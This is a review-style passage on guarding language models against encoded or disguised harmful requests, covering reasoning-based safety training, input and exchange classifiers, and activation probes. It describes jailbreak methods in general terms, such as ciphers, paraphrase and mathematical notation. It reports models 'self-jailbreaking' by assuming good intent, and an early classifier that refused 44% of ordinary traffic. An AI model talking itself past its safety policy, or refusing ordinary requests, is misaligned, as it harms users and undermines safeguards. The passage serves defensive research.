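OpenAI found that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at both refusing disguised harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The harmless requests came from XSTest, which is plainly worded, so the comparison doesn't measure how well o1 separates harmful from harmless requests when the text is encoded. The commentary *On Deliberative Alignment* considers it plausible that working out what a user wants and then checking the policy will stop most disguised requests. It also points out that the attacks in these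 tests were designed against models without this training, and that new attacks would target the reasoning itself.

A reasoning model can also decode a request correctly and still fail to apply the policy. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024) found that o1 was safer overall than earlier models but remained weak against requests in mathematical notation. The model may not have recognised the harm in that notation, or it may have recognised the harm and carried on with what looked like a mathematics problem.

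Other evidence favours the second possibility in at least some models. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that after training on harmless mathematics or programming problems, reasoning models could talk themselves into answering even unencoded harmful requests, for instance by assuming the user had good intentions. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in models with deliberative training to the base model. So learning to reason about a policy doesn't necessarily remove the older tendencies that the reasoning is supposed to override.

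OpenAI's method partly addresses this problem. It fine-tunes the model on examples of reasoning that cites the safety policy, then uses reinforcement learning to reward replies that comply with it. The models Yong and Bach studied had learned to reason for other purposes, and that training did not teach them to consult a safety policy. Their result is therefore stronger evidence that adding reasoning ability without safety reasoning is risky than that combining the two fails.

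The language a model reasons in may also matter. A small experiment in BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* suggests that if a model reasons in the language of the prompt, safety training with English reasoning may not prepare it to reason safely in other languages. BlueDot presents this explanation as an interpretation, not a proof. Translating the reasoning used in training might correct the problem. Another option, closer to canonicalisation, would be to have the model always reason about safety in English.

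### Classifiers that read requests and replies

If the model's own judgement fails, a separate classifier can still stop the reply. When the model answers in ordinary prose, a classifier that reads replies doesn't need to decode the request, however many transformations the user applied, because the model has already done so.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team chose classifiers partly because fine-tuning the model on successful attacks had not generalised reliably in early experiments, for example from ordinary text to code.

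The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain language about what to allow and what to block. It might allow explanations of school chemistry and block help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training wrote requests and replies in each category. Sharma and colleagues then augmented these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt, applying known methods of getting past refusal, and combining these techniques. They also added harmless material from other sources. For the first version, they augmented both harmful and harmless examples.

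One classifier reads the request, and another scores the reply after each token and can stop it partway through. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the first version, and none found a method that worked on all ten target questions. But that version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so its resistance to attacks is weak evidence that it could recognise harm.

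The team then expanded the harmless part of the constitution, added more kinds of augmentation and reset the thresholds. They tested the new version on chemical weapons questions with 5,681 attacks built from techniques and transformations that were not in the augmented training data. The guarded system blocked over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model alone. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, with a larger increase for questions about chemistry. The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

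This is among the better evidence that training on some transformations helps with others. With the amount of training data held fixed, classifiers generally detected more attacks when the augmentation used more kinds of transformation. Larger classifiers also did better, and for those that classify requests, the difference in performance between familiar and held-out attacks shrank with size.

The attacks in the test combined several techniques, but Sharma and colleagues report one figure for all of them, without separating new combinations of familiar transformations from entirely new transformations. They also used their collection of attacks to set the thresholds, so the 95% may be somewhat optimistic.

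Replies can be transformed as well as requests, which removes the advantage of reading the replies. Sharma and colleagues trained the request classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication. Some replies also look harmless unless the reader knows the question, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it. If the user has defined a code, the definition is part of the classifier's input.

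An exchange classifier takes more compute, so a lighter first stage checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the full classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on the protected model's activations, and it sent about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier.

In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

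| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Serious vulnerabilities per million test queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Testers found 2, 5 and 1 vulnerabilities in the three newer systems, too few to rank the systems by vulnerability rate. Together, the newer systems had 8 in about 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design, so reading the exchange probably helped. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the systems protected different Claude models and the rewards for testers changed. Experts outside the main testing programme, using automated tools and great effort, also found methods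 that worked against the third system on all the questions.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. The 0.073% in the first row is a fairer baseline because it comes from their own version of the older design. Compared with that version, the final design reduced refusals modestly and computation by a very large amount.

All these refusal rates describe ordinary traffic, which is mostly plain text. If one conversation in 10,000 contained a cipher, a classifier that blocked every cipher would add only 0.01 percentage points to the refusal rate. The figures therefore show that the system affects few users, but not whether it can distinguish harmful from harmless requests in transformed text.

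These classifiers cover a narrow range of severe harms. A developer might accept blocking coded conversations about dangerous chemistry, but blocking them on every subject would interfere with puzzles, programming and language lessons.

### Paying for decoding, and judges that cannot decode

Decoding requires extra computation. With the rewriting guardrail, a harmless request takes three runs of a language model: one to rewrite the input, one to respond to the rewritten version and one to answer the original. A separate check for refusals adds more. Reasoning models instead use extra computation to write additional text before they answer.

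The savings that Cunningham and colleagues achieved suggest that a first stage that uses little compute could reduce this by sending only unusual text to the decoder and ordinary prose straight to the judge. This should work for most ciphers, which are easy to spot. It would help less with rewording, because a reworded request looks like any other, and Addepalli and colleagues found that refusal can fail on reworded requests too. The judge would still have to interpret those requests correctly without decoding.

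A judge that uses little compute may be unable to decode requests that the protected model can. Ball and colleagues proved that some filters must fail in this situation. Broomfield and colleagues therefore recommend a rewriting model at least as capable as the one it protects, and used GPT-4o for both in their experiment. The rewriting model can then usually decode whatever the protected model can, although the two may make different mistakes on any given attempt.

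Probes need less computation than separate classifiers because they use the protected model's own activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations. On a fixed set of attacks, their best probe, on Claude Sonnet 4, nearly matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging their scores worked better than using either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers.

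The *Trojan-Speak* results suggest that a probe can detect harm only in text that the model has decoded. If a model can decode a composition only by writing it out, the probe has to keep running as the model writes, so that it can stop the reply when the plain text appears.

Developers can locate a failure by giving the same judge the original request, the transformed request, and the system's decoding of the transformed request, using both harmful requests and matched harmless ones. If the judge separates harmful from harmless requests well in the original text but poorly in the decoded text, the decoder is at fault, and more training on ciphers would help. If the judge separates them well in both but poorly in the transformed text, the system can decode and judge the request but doesn't do so before it answers. The model then needs practice in using the decoded request to decide whether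 to refuse.
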